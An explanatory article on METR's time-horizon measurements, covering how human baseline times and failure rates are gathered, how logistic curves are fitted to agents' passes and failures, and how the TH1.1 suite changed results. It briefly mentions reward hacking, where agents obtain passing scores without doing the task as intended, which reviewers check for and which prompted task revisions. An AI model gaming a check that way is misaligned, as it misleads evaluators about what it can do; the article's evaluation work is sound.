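# Task length and difficulty for humans and AI in capability benchmarks

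## What task length and difficulty mean in a benchmark

A capability benchmark is a set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Some benchmarks record how long a skilled person needs to finish each task. Evaluators treat tasks that take longer as harder and express an AI system's ability as a length of human work. The best-known example comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on 170 software and research tasks and ran AI systems on the same tasks. Their method depends on the testable assumption that attempts fail more often as tasks get longer.

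The systems that attempt such tasks are usually AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results, so the model can work through a task in many steps. Many tasks are scored as right or wrong. Where the score is continuous, the evaluators choose a threshold and count every result that reaches it as a success. A human baseline is a timed attempt at a benchmark task by a person with relevant skills (a baseliner), under conditions close to the AI's. METR's outside baseliners had an average of about five years of experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, recorded their screens, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast.

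### Length, human failure and AI failure

These attempts yield three numbers that people do not usually distinguish when they talk about how hard a task is. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. The human failure rate is the share of people's attempts that miss the pass mark, and the AI failure rate is the same share for a given AI system. Difficulty, strictly speaking, is how likely an attempt is to fail, so it can be stated only for a specified group of people or AI system. Length is a guide to difficulty only if attempts at longer tasks fail more often.

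A long task can be easier for people than a short one, as two invented examples show. Copying a handwritten ledger into a spreadsheet takes a clerk forty hours, and 98 of 100 competent clerks produce an acceptable copy. A riddle with a catch in its wording takes two minutes, and 80 of 100 clever people get it wrong. The ledger takes 1,200 times as long as the riddle, but people fail the riddle forty times as often. These figures don't determine how an AI system would do. It might know the riddle from its training data but lose its place halfway through the ledger, or it might copy the ledger perfectly but miss the catch in the riddle.

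METR would not count copying the ledger as a forty-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current measurements, requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the ledger is a one-hour task done forty times, because forty clerks could each copy part of it in an hour. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The rule is reasonable, but it also excludes many of the long, easy jobs that would weaken the link between length and failure.

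AI models can also fail at real work that takes people little time. Kwa and colleagues used several open issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the simplest of which required adding short comments to ten Python files. The repository's maintainers needed less than five minutes, while AI models failed in all 30 runs. An outside contractor who was new to the code took 93 minutes, so the task's length depends on who is timed.

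### Why evaluators chose human time

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from January 2026, host Daniel Filan listed several alternatives to time as a scale of difficulty: a rating from 1 to 10, the years of education a task requires, the share of people who succeed, or a competitive rating like those used in chess. Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper, began his case for time with a problem in typical benchmarks, which is that their tasks are similar in difficulty. Systems score close to zero on a new benchmark, later ones approach the maximum, and researchers then move to a harder benchmark. To compare a system from 2017 with one from 2025, they have to judge by impression how much harder the later benchmark is.

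Results in the 2025 paper illustrate the defect. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 98% and 100% on METR's set of tasks that take people seconds, which hardly distinguishes them, but 25% and 58% on the set that takes people minutes to hours. GPT-3 scored 65% on the short tasks and zero on the longer ones. Human time puts both sets on one scale, which can then measure both weak and strong systems. People also understand minutes and hours without training, unlike a score of 58% on a particular benchmark, and can use them to compare different kinds of tasks, such as looking up a fact and repairing a simulation.

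Filan pointed out that human time doesn't reflect how few people can do a task. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for those who know how, but far fewer people know how, so in that sense the equation is harder. Rein agreed, and said that METR wants to leave this factor out. Existing benchmarks already rank questions by how few people can answer them, and AI systems have done well on those, up to the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, while still struggling with errands slightly more involved than booking a flight. Rein suggested that timing only people with the necessary expertise may give a measure closer to the number of actions a task requires, but he called this speculative and added that METR had not tested every alternative measure against time. METR therefore has reasons for using human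 time as its scale, but nobody has yet shown that it is the best available predictor of failure.

Rein also preferred time to the share of people who succeed because he thinks failures carry less information. A baseliner may fail because they lack practice with a particular tool, because they get bored, or because a bonus for each success makes it profitable to abandon a slow task and start another. A success is firmer evidence because it shows that someone with these skills can do the task in this time. METR therefore calculates length from successful attempts alone. In the invented example, the riddle would have a length of two minutes, and the 80 people who got it wrong would not affect that figure. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this practice biases lengths downward, most of all on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeed.

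The idea of measuring AI against human time has been credited to Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed describing general AI systems by the time limit at which they outperform most human experts. A "1-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would do better than most knowledgeable people who have a month of working hours for the same task. Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra had used a related notion, the "effective horizon length" of a task, in earlier work estimating the computation needed to train transformative AI. Ngo's proposal gives people a fixed time and compares their results with the AI's, whereas METR mostly measures how long people take to reach a fixed result.

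*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 forum essay, raises a more basic objection. Claude Shannon needed about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can demand muscle, computation, persuasion or scientific insight, and the essay questions whether hours can measure difficulty across all of them. This is a good argument against defining difficulty as time, but a weaker one against using time as a predictor within a restricted set of tasks. The essay itself grants that many tasks get harder as they take longer, other things being equal, though how often other things are equal in a given benchmark is an empirical question.

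### Logarithms and the geometric mean

Task lengths in the 2025 paper run from 1 second to 30 hours, a ratio of 108,000. On a linear axis, tasks of 30 seconds or less would fall within the first 0.03% of the line. Evaluators therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from one minute to two is as wide as the step from four hours to eight, and the whole range is just under 17 doublings.

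A logarithmic scale also suits the way people's times vary. In a March analysis, METR (2026) modelled each successful attempt's time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and estimated that 80% of these times fall within a factor of about three of the true length. For a one-hour task, that range is about 20 minutes to three hours. Both ends are equally far from one hour on a logarithmic scale, whereas in minutes the slow end is three times as far away as the fast end.

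Averages should reflect this too, and METR combines the times of successful attempts by their geometric mean. This means multiplying the times together and taking the root that matches their number, which is the same as averaging the logarithms and converting back. If three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours, the product is 16 and its cube root is about 2.5 hours, while the arithmetic mean is 3.7 hours. If the slowest person had taken 16 hours, the geometric mean would have risen to only 3.2 hours and the arithmetic mean to 6.3. Kwa and colleagues report that the geometric mean also predicts AI performance better. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that switching to arithmetic means would change average times by about 25%. That is a small change on a scale where the longest tasks are 100,000 times as long as the shortest, but it matters to anyone who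 reads a task length as a literal number of hours.

Recorded task lengths remain noisy even after averaging. Under METR's March model, the geometric mean of three successful attempts at a task is usually within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length. If no baseliner succeeded, or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length, and METR found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four. A task recorded as one hour could therefore easily be longer than one recorded as two hours.

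### The three METR suites

The 170 tasks in the 2025 paper come from three suites. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) contains 66 single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing a file, deciding which team should look into an alert, routing a request, completing a word of code, or doing simple arithmetic. METR wrote them because its other tasks all took at least a minute, which was too long for early systems such as GPT-2 to succeed at any. METR timed its own staff on the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web application, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead. It first wrote 71 tasks, then dropped those that more than one of the staff being timed failed. This filter guards against faulty questions, but it also removes short tasks that people often get wrong, such as the riddle.

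HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks, from 1 minute to 30 hours long, in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. They fall into 46 families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. The designers aimed for realistic tasks rather than the hardest possible ones. An agent or a person can solve every task by typing commands and editing text. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 of the tasks.

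RE-Bench, the third suite, consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, such as repairing a language model whose internal word representations have been scrambled. METR assigns each problem a length of 8 hours because baseliners had a fixed 8 hours in which to score as high as they could. The pass mark is the average score of those who spent between 7 and 9 hours. HCAST baseliners instead work towards a fixed target score, and the time they take is measured. RE-Bench is the suite closest to Ngo's original comparison because it fixes the time and measures the score. Since the pass mark is an average, some of the human attempts behind it will normally fall short of it.

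Kwa and colleagues give examples from across the range:

| Task length | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script (a file of commands) from "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md" |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files |
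| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies to run on a graphics processor, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up |

In January, METR (2026) released an updated suite of 228 tasks, including 157 from HCAST and five from RE-Bench. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR has human baseline times for only five of the 31, so the task lengths at the long end are largely informed guesses.

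### The 50% time horizon

METR uses these lengths and the agents' passes and failures to calculate its main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length at which a curve fitted to an AI system's results predicts that the system will succeed half the time. In the 2025 paper, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes. Task length is the time people take, so o3's horizon doesn't show how long it can work unattended, and agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours.

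METR's calculation uses the logarithm of the time a human takes as the measure of a task's difficulty. Item response theory, the family of statistical methods that inspired it, would instead estimate difficulty from the pattern of passes and failures. METR's approach makes the result easy to read because it gives ability in hours, but it assumes that success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent passed 60% of tasks at every length from a second to a day, there would be no length at which it succeeded half the time, so its ability could not be expressed in hours.

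## Timed human attempts: how often people succeed as tasks get longer

METR recorded people's failures as well as their times, so its data offer a first test of the assumption that attempts fail more often as tasks get longer. In the attempts behind the 2025 paper, people succeeded 95% of the time on tasks that take seconds, and between half and two-thirds of the time on tasks that take minutes to hours. On the longer tasks, their success rate was often below half. But METR arranged these attempts to measure how long tasks take rather than how often people fail, and its choices about recruitment, pay and scoring all affect the failure rate.

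### How METR collected the attempts

Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Nearly all of that time went into HCAST and RE-Bench, because an attempt at a SWAA task lasts only seconds. HCAST baseliners worked on Vivaria, an open-source platform for evaluating AI agents. They generally received the same instructions as the agents, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. Reviewers checked recordings of their screens and audio for cheating, and METR threw out attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. RE-Bench baseliners came from the same pool but had access to AI tools, so their scores may overstate what people achieve unaided.

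According to *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin's critique in the online publication Transformer, the HCAST team paid its baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, plus two bonuses. Anyone who completed a task earned a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time spent by everyone who attempted it. The fastest person also earned their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. If a task took four hours on average, someone on $80 an hour would earn a $160 bonus for completing it, or $480 if they were the fastest.

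For SWAA, METR timed its own staff and was more lenient about some wrong answers. Four people attempted each multiple-choice task, and each could select only one answer, so they couldn't try every option. Three people attempted each fill-in-the-blank task, and they could keep entering answers until they got it right or decided to skip. A wrong first answer to an arithmetic problem added a few seconds to their time but didn't count as a failure.

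### Success rates by suite

| Attempts counted | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 236 | 249 | 95% |
| HCAST and RE-Bench, main text of the 2025 paper | 286 | 558 | 51% |
| HCAST alone, appendix to the paper | 286 | about 460 | 62% |

The success rate on the longer tasks depends on which total is used. In their main text, Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes in 558 attempts (51%) at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. In an appendix, they attribute the same 286 successes to HCAST alone, out of about 460 attempts (62%), and they don't reconcile the two totals. The other 174 or so attempts weren't all failures. Some had problems such as forbidden AI tools, and some may have been attempts at HCAST tasks that the paper left out. Neither percentage is an exact success rate, but both are far below 95%.

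The 95% success rate is partly due to selection, because METR dropped five of its 71 draft SWAA tasks after more than one person failed them. The effect is probably small. If the 249 attempts exclude the dropped tasks, and three or four people attempted each of those five, with at least two failing, then including them would lower the success rate to between 88% and 91%. Allowing unlimited answers on fill-in-the-blank tasks also raises the rate, by an amount that can't be calculated from the published totals.

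The gap between the suites is still poor evidence about the effect of length, because the suites also differ in many other ways. A METR employee choosing among four file names has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly and no reason to give up after three seconds, whereas a contractor on HCAST may have to write a working program and can quit at any point.

Comparisons among the HCAST tasks are more informative, since the pool of people, the platform and the pay stay the same. Kwa and colleagues plotted human success against task length and found that longer tasks often had a success rate below 50%. All of the tasks are possible, since METR confirmed that someone had completed each one at least once, though in many cases that person was a METR staff member whose attempt doesn't count as a baseline. RE-Bench doesn't belong in this comparison because its pass mark is an average human score,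 which many attempts will miss however easy or hard the problem is.

### The human time horizon

METR's curve-fitting method can also estimate a 50% time horizon for people. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues reasoned that a person's horizon should equal the time they have to spend, so they expected a horizon of around eight hours. The fitted value was only about 1.5 hours.

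The expected figure of eight hours follows from the way people's speeds vary. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the March analysis that estimated this variation, the natural logarithm of a successful time has a standard deviation of 0.78 around the true value. Suppose that everyone who starts a task would finish it eventually, and that only the eight-hour limit stops them. The share who finish in time would then fall with task length as follows:

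| True task length | Share finishing within 8 hours |
|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 98% |
| 4 hours | 81% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 19% |

The time limit alone would therefore produce a horizon of exactly eight hours. It would cause about two failures in every 100 attempts at a 1.5-hour task, compared with 50 on METR's fitted curve. The spread was estimated only from people who succeeded, so it probably misses some slow workers, but even if the standard deviation were twice as large, 86% would finish a 1.5-hour task in time. Most failures on tasks of this length must therefore have a cause other than the time limit.

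The time limit matters more on longer tasks, and it can give two tasks the same recorded length even when their human failure rates are very different. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the pseudonymous writer abstractapplic (2025) describes two imaginary tasks. Completion times are spread evenly from 1 to 10 hours for the first and from 1 to 100 hours for the second. If everyone stops at eight hours and METR averages only the successful times, both tasks receive a length of about four hours, although 78% of people would finish the first and only 7% would finish the second.

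METR also describes an error in the opposite direction. Human times are noisy, so the tasks with the longest recorded times will include many whose times are too high by chance. A task recorded as twelve hours may really take six. These random errors put easier tasks among the long ones and harder tasks among the short ones, which tends to make human success seem to decline more gently with task length than it does.

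Kwa and colleagues consider the human horizon of 1.5 hours artificially low, so they reject the comparison that would put o3, at about 110 minutes, ahead of the professionals METR hired. A forum essay, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, bases a new measure on a similar comparison. It defines an AI system's horizon as the task length at which the system's success curve crosses the human curve, instead of the length at which it falls to 50%. The idea is reasonable, since people are unreliable on long tasks too and a fixed threshold ignores this. But if boredom and pay kept people from finishing long tasks they could have completed, the human curve is too low at that end, so the curves cross at too great a length and the AI system looks better than it is.

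### Failure and abandonment

METR attributes the low figure to many baseliners failing for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI system, such as missing expertise, boredom or the chance to earn more on another task. Kwa and colleagues designed the payment scheme to get as many successful attempts as possible, and it encouraged people to guess quickly or quit early. Answering too early is one of the few single mistakes that carry a penalty on HCAST tasks.

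The bonus rules show how this could work. Suppose a baseliner on $80 an hour has spent two hours on a task with a four-hour average, and thinks she needs six more hours and has an even chance of success. Ignoring the speed bonus, she will earn about $93 an hour on average if she stays. If she can switch to a series of one-hour tasks, each with a 90% chance of success, she will average $116 an hour. Staying would lose her about $136 over the six hours. On a ten-minute task with the same proportions, she would lose less than $6, which is hardly worth the trouble of switching. People therefore have more reason to abandon long tasks than short ones, even when the chance of success is the same.

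An abandoned attempt is some evidence that a task is difficult, though weaker evidence than eight hours of work that ends in a wrong answer. The pay scheme mainly encourages people to leave when an attempt is going badly, and some of them would have failed anyway, including half of those in the invented baseliner's position. If that baseliner instead had only an hour left and a 90% chance of success, they would earn about $224 for the hour and would stay.

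A task can be hard because it requires expertise that a person lacks. In the AXRP interview, Rein described a task that involves finding two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short code. Attacks on the original algorithm are well known, but a person has to recognise which of them apply and then adapt them. Rein said that the task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions. A cryptographer might finish it in a day, while a capable web developer might never finish it. If longer HCAST tasks also tend to be more specialised, human success would fall with length even if length itself had no effect. METR's totals don't separate the effects of length and specialisation, or those of skill and familiarity. In METR's trial with its own code, a maintainer fixed an issue in 20 minutes, while a contractor spent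 113 minutes on the same issue and produced a patch that scored 0.25 out of 1.

METR says that a "substantial fraction" of human failures were irrelevant, but doesn't give a number. How much of the decline remains after excluding them depends on the size of that fraction. At the human horizon of 1.5 hours, 50 of every 100 attempts fail. Excluding 25 of those failures would leave 50 successes in 75 attempts, or 67%. Excluding 40 would raise the rate to 83%. To reach the 98% that the eight-hour limit alone would allow, METR would have to exclude 49 of the 50. These corrected rates are generous, because they assume that people who gave up were as likely to succeed as those who continued. Abandonment seems more likely to exaggerate the decline in human success than to account for all of it.

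Better records of failed attempts could show more about how hard tasks are for people. A success rate counts someone who leaves after 20 minutes the same as someone who is still stuck after eight hours, although the two attempts are very different evidence about the task. Rein agreed that a failure by someone with reasonable expertise suggests the task is harder, but thought METR would need many more people per task to use such failures well. With enough people, statistical methods could correct the task lengths by treating the time spent on a failed attempt as the least that person would have needed to finish.

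### Time spent reading instructions

Measured length also has problems on short tasks, where people usually succeed. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead is much the same whether the task itself is easy or hard.

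A fixed overhead makes short tasks look more alike than they are. If reading the instructions takes three minutes, a task with three minutes of real work is recorded as six minutes long, and one with nine minutes of real work as twelve. The second task requires three times as much work but is recorded as only twice as long. On an eight-hour task, the extra three minutes would be negligible. SWAA avoids most of the problem because its timer starts after the general instructions and stops when the person answers. METR therefore timed a one-minute HCAST task differently from a 30-second SWAA task, which makes their lengths harder to compare.

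Kwa and colleagues also saw baseliners spend more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to set up port forwarding, a way of redirecting network traffic. METR had designed the tasks to require little project-specific background, but people still had to refresh their general knowledge. This part of a task's length depends on what the person has forgotten, so someone who had used the technique the previous week would finish sooner. METR notes that AI agents need to look up fewer things than people do, so these minutes may add to a task's length without making it harder for an AI system.

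### Who the baseliners were

Witkin's main criticism of the human data is that METR generalized from a small, unrepresentative group. The HCAST team recruited 140 people, mostly through METR employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from a top-100 university worldwide. They made 563 attempts, or about four each. Witkin estimates that each HCAST task in the 2025 paper was timed on around three successful attempts, probably fewer for the hardest tasks, with the same people making many of them. He argues that nobody can infer how long software engineers in general take from three members of one social network.

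This is a fair criticism of individual task lengths, and it applies even more to success rates. With three attempts at a task, the only possible success rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Researchers have to pool many tasks of similar length to see a decline, and the pooled figures are still rough. If people succeeded in 18 of 40 attempts at tasks of similar length, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The real uncertainty would be greater, because several of the attempts might be by the same person or at the same task.

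A narrow pool is less of a problem if its members differ from other engineers only in speed. People who were twice as fast at everything would halve every task length and leave the order of the tasks unchanged. But METR's baseliners could also differ in what they know, which would change the order. The pool could also bias success rates in either direction. Graduates of leading universities may succeed more often than the average engineer, while contractors who can leave at any time may give up sooner than employees who have to finish the job.

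In METR's January note, one of the 2025 paper's main authors answered critics in general, without naming Witkin. The author accepted that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than METR's baseliners. In response to concerns about the small number of attempts per task, the author said that METR had added random noise to the human times and found that its results hardly changed. Because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even errors that grow or shrink with length would have little effect on the estimated growth in AI capability. Kwa told abstractapplic that the sample was small because METR had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people.

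METR's answer defends the growth rate well, but it doesn't establish how human success changes with task length. AI horizons doubled nearly 12 times, so that trend can hold even if the estimated length of each task is far off. The decline in human success within HCAST, however, depends heavily on the long tasks, and according to the January note, most of those have no human baseline. Some lack one because everyone who tried them failed, which is evidence that people find them hard, but others were never tried and so provide no evidence either way.

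Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, so people earned more by taking longer. This is true of someone with no other task to start, but someone with more tasks waiting earns the hourly rate either way and collects more bonuses by finishing sooner. METR reports that people left tasks to start others, which suggests that many had more work available, and the speed bonus was another reason not to stall. The objection applies more to METR's task lengths than to its success rates, because working slowly lengthens the recorded time of a success but doesn't make it a failure unless the person reaches the eight-hour limit.

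In the comments on the Transformer article, a reader suggested that METR or another group could test this objection by seeing whether people with different incentives finish the same tasks sooner. Witkin said he would consider writing up more concrete predictions. He also maintained that METR's graph is too noisy to justify changing one's view, except perhaps for someone who doubts that AI is improving at software engineering at all. If participants were paid enough to stay with one task for the full eight hours, the test would also show how many of the failures on long tasks came from people leaving for better-paid work.

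## AI agents on the same tasks: how success falls with human time

People sometimes fail tasks because they get bored or can earn more elsewhere, which distorts the human failure rate. Pay doesn't affect AI agents, and evaluators can run them on the same task many times, so METR has fuller data on agents than on people. Agents' success rate falls steeply as the time people need for a task increases. The best agents of early 2025 completed nearly every task that takes people under four minutes, but fewer than one in ten of those that take over about four hours. Agents do sometimes give up, though. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and attributed half of them to the agent abandoning the task too early.

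### From runs to a curve

For the 2025 paper, METR ran each agent about eight times on every task, and it now does six runs per task. Before those runs, staff try the model on a separate, smaller set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Reviewers then check for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, and rescore runs where necessary.

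METR next turns every result into a pass or a fail, using the same pass marks as for people. If the mark is 0.8, an agent that scores 0.79 fails, just as one that did nothing would.

An agent that is good at crosswords will probably pass most of the crossword tasks, so nine crosswords provide less evidence about its general ability than nine unrelated tasks would. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of nine has a weight of one third, so the family counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

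METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's weighted results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half. The formula is easier to read as odds of success, p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

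A computer searches for the values of h and β that give the smallest weighted total of penalties across the passes and failures. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the actual result. If the curve gives a 77% chance of success, the penalty is 0.26 for a pass and about 1.5 for a failure. METR adds a regularization term to the total, which discourages extreme parameter values. In March 2026, it corrected a mistake in this term that had raised the horizons of recent models by up to about 20%.

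### A worked example

In the 2025 paper, o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve predicts success four times in five, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was between four and six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose that o3's was five times shorter, or 22 minutes. At that length the odds of success are 4 to 1, so 5^β = 4 and β is about 0.86, using natural logarithms. These two values fix the rest of the curve:

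| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 27.5 minutes | 77% |
| 55 minutes | 64% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 3 hours 40 minutes | 36% |
| 8 hours | 22% |
| 30 hours | 8% |

Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^0.86, or about 1.8. How much this lowers the success rate depends on the starting length. Going from 55 to 110 minutes lowers it by 14 percentage points, while going from one minute to two lowers it by only about one. The decline is gradual. On this curve, an agent with a horizon of under two hours would still pass more than one in five eight-hour tasks.

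### Success at 50% and at 80%

The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement. The ratio between the two horizons is 4^(1/β), which depends only on β. A ratio of four means that β is 1, and a ratio of six means that it is about 0.77. A larger ratio means a shallower curve, on which task length makes less difference to success.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an unusually wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated them at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The ratio is almost 11, so β is about 0.58, and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.5. The Decoder noted that older models had about the same 80% horizon and concluded that Opus 4.5 had improved mainly on long tasks.

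The curve may instead be flat because the suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more at the time. A few unexpected passes among them would flatten the whole curve, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% horizon. One way to guard against this is to fit all AI systems with the same steepness and let only their horizons differ. With the β of 0.86 from the worked example, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would correspond to an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, about twice the published one.

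In a research note, METR tried giving every system's curve the same steepness, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this approach again in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They fitted the curves to part of the data and scored the predictions on the rest. A shared steepness did better than separate ones on 11 of their 12 measures. This suggests that much of the variation in steepness between systems is noise, though it doesn't prove that Opus 4.5's shallow curve was. It also supports a simple account of difficulty, in which doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by roughly the same factor for weak and strong systems.

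### The decline in the 2025 results

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the original paper, reports that the models of the time had a success rate of almost 100% on tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, and less than 10% on tasks that take more than about 4 hours. These are the two figures people quote most often. Later models have long since surpassed the second, but it still accurately describes how success fell with task length for that generation of models.

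The logistic curve fits these results only roughly. With a one-hour horizon, close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a β of 0.86, predicted success is 91% at 4 minutes, 23% at 4 hours and 14% at 8 hours. The actual decline appears somewhat steeper, but with so few long tasks the difference could easily be due to chance.

Kwa and colleagues also averaged each task's success rate over all 16 models in their study, from GPT-2 to o3, and compared these averages with the logarithm of human time. A line fitted to the data had an R² of about 0.8, meaning that task length accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in average success.

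Some of that strong fit comes from combining suites. GPT-3 passed most of the SWAA tasks but none of the longer ones, so its whole decline occurs between suites and could reflect any difference between them, not just task length. Kwa and colleagues saw this effect in their plots, where success drops abruptly between the SWAA and HCAST tasks, at a length of about one minute. A smooth curve in log time cannot capture that drop.

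The change from answering a question to operating a computer is a likelier cause of the drop from SWAA to HCAST than the time people spend reading HCAST instructions, at least for early models that had little practice with tools. Reading time probably doesn't explain the drop because it makes a short HCAST task look longer than the work it contains, so agents should do better than its recorded length predicts. Length was still related to failure within the longer suites, where the best models passed most of the shorter tasks and few of those over four hours, and that part of the decline can't come from the difference between SWAA and HCAST.

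### Why averages hide the variation between tasks

Even with an R² of 0.8, task length does not reliably predict whether an agent will pass a particular task near its horizon. METR's current measurements page gives results for GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of these tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

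GPT-5 either passed all six runs or failed all six on about two-thirds of these two-hour tasks. If only length mattered, each run would have been close to a coin toss, with a 1 in 64 chance of six successes and the same chance of six failures, so about 3% of the tasks would have had uniform results. Most of the uncertainty about whether GPT-5 would pass a two-hour task was therefore uncertainty about which task it was. Someone who had seen the earlier runs could predict the result correctly at least five times in six, compared with about half the time for someone who knew only the length.

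R² can be high even if success rates differ a great deal among tasks of similar length, for two reasons. First, averaging over 16 models and about 128 runs per task removes most of the luck in individual runs, along with the peculiarities of individual models. Second, the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, and the contrast between the extremes raises R². The same scatter would give a much lower R² among tasks of one to four hours alone.

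Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with the same human time "vary widely in difficulty for models". They also found that models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between two models' results. If a suite's two-hour tasks happen to be easy for models, every model's estimated time horizon will be higher. The estimated level of ability is therefore less certain than the ranking of models tested on the same suite.

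### Time Horizon 1.1

METR replaced the original suite in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, or TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or openings for reward hacking. It then estimated new horizons for 14 models, including these:

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Confidence interval, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
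| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

These figures predate the correction of March 2026. The models hadn't changed, but GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR had also switched to different software for running the agents, and GPT-4o and o3 did slightly worse on it. But when METR ran three models on the new suite with both programs, their horizons hardly differed, so most of the change came from the tasks. A horizon therefore depends on which tasks of each length the suite contains, as we would expect from the scatter in GPT-5's results.

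Nguyen and Fithian used the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and the results of 26 AI systems to check whether difficulty rises steadily with length. They estimated each task's difficulty from the pattern of passes and failures, as in item response theory. In their model, difficulty is the sum of a smooth function of human time, an effect shared by all tasks in the same family, and a deviation specific to the task. The function can curve to fit the data but can never decrease.

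AI success rates fell in close to a straight line against the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but were nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was barely harder for AI systems than a 3-minute one, while a 5-hour task was much harder than a 30-minute one, although both are roughly tenfold increases in length. Because success rates at 2 and 30 minutes are so similar, a small change in ability can move a system's horizon a long way. Suppose a system succeeds on 52% of 2-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks, with an even decline in log time between them. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 8 minutes. If its success rate were two percentage points lower at every length, its horizon would be 2 minutes.

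The flat stretch is good evidence that length can fail to track difficulty over part of the range even when the two are closely related overall. The human times may partly explain it, because they include minutes spent reading instructions, which blur the differences between short HCAST tasks. The version of the logistic curve that allowed for the flat stretch predicted results on unseen data better than the version with a straight line, though this doesn't settle whether a logistic curve is the right shape at all.

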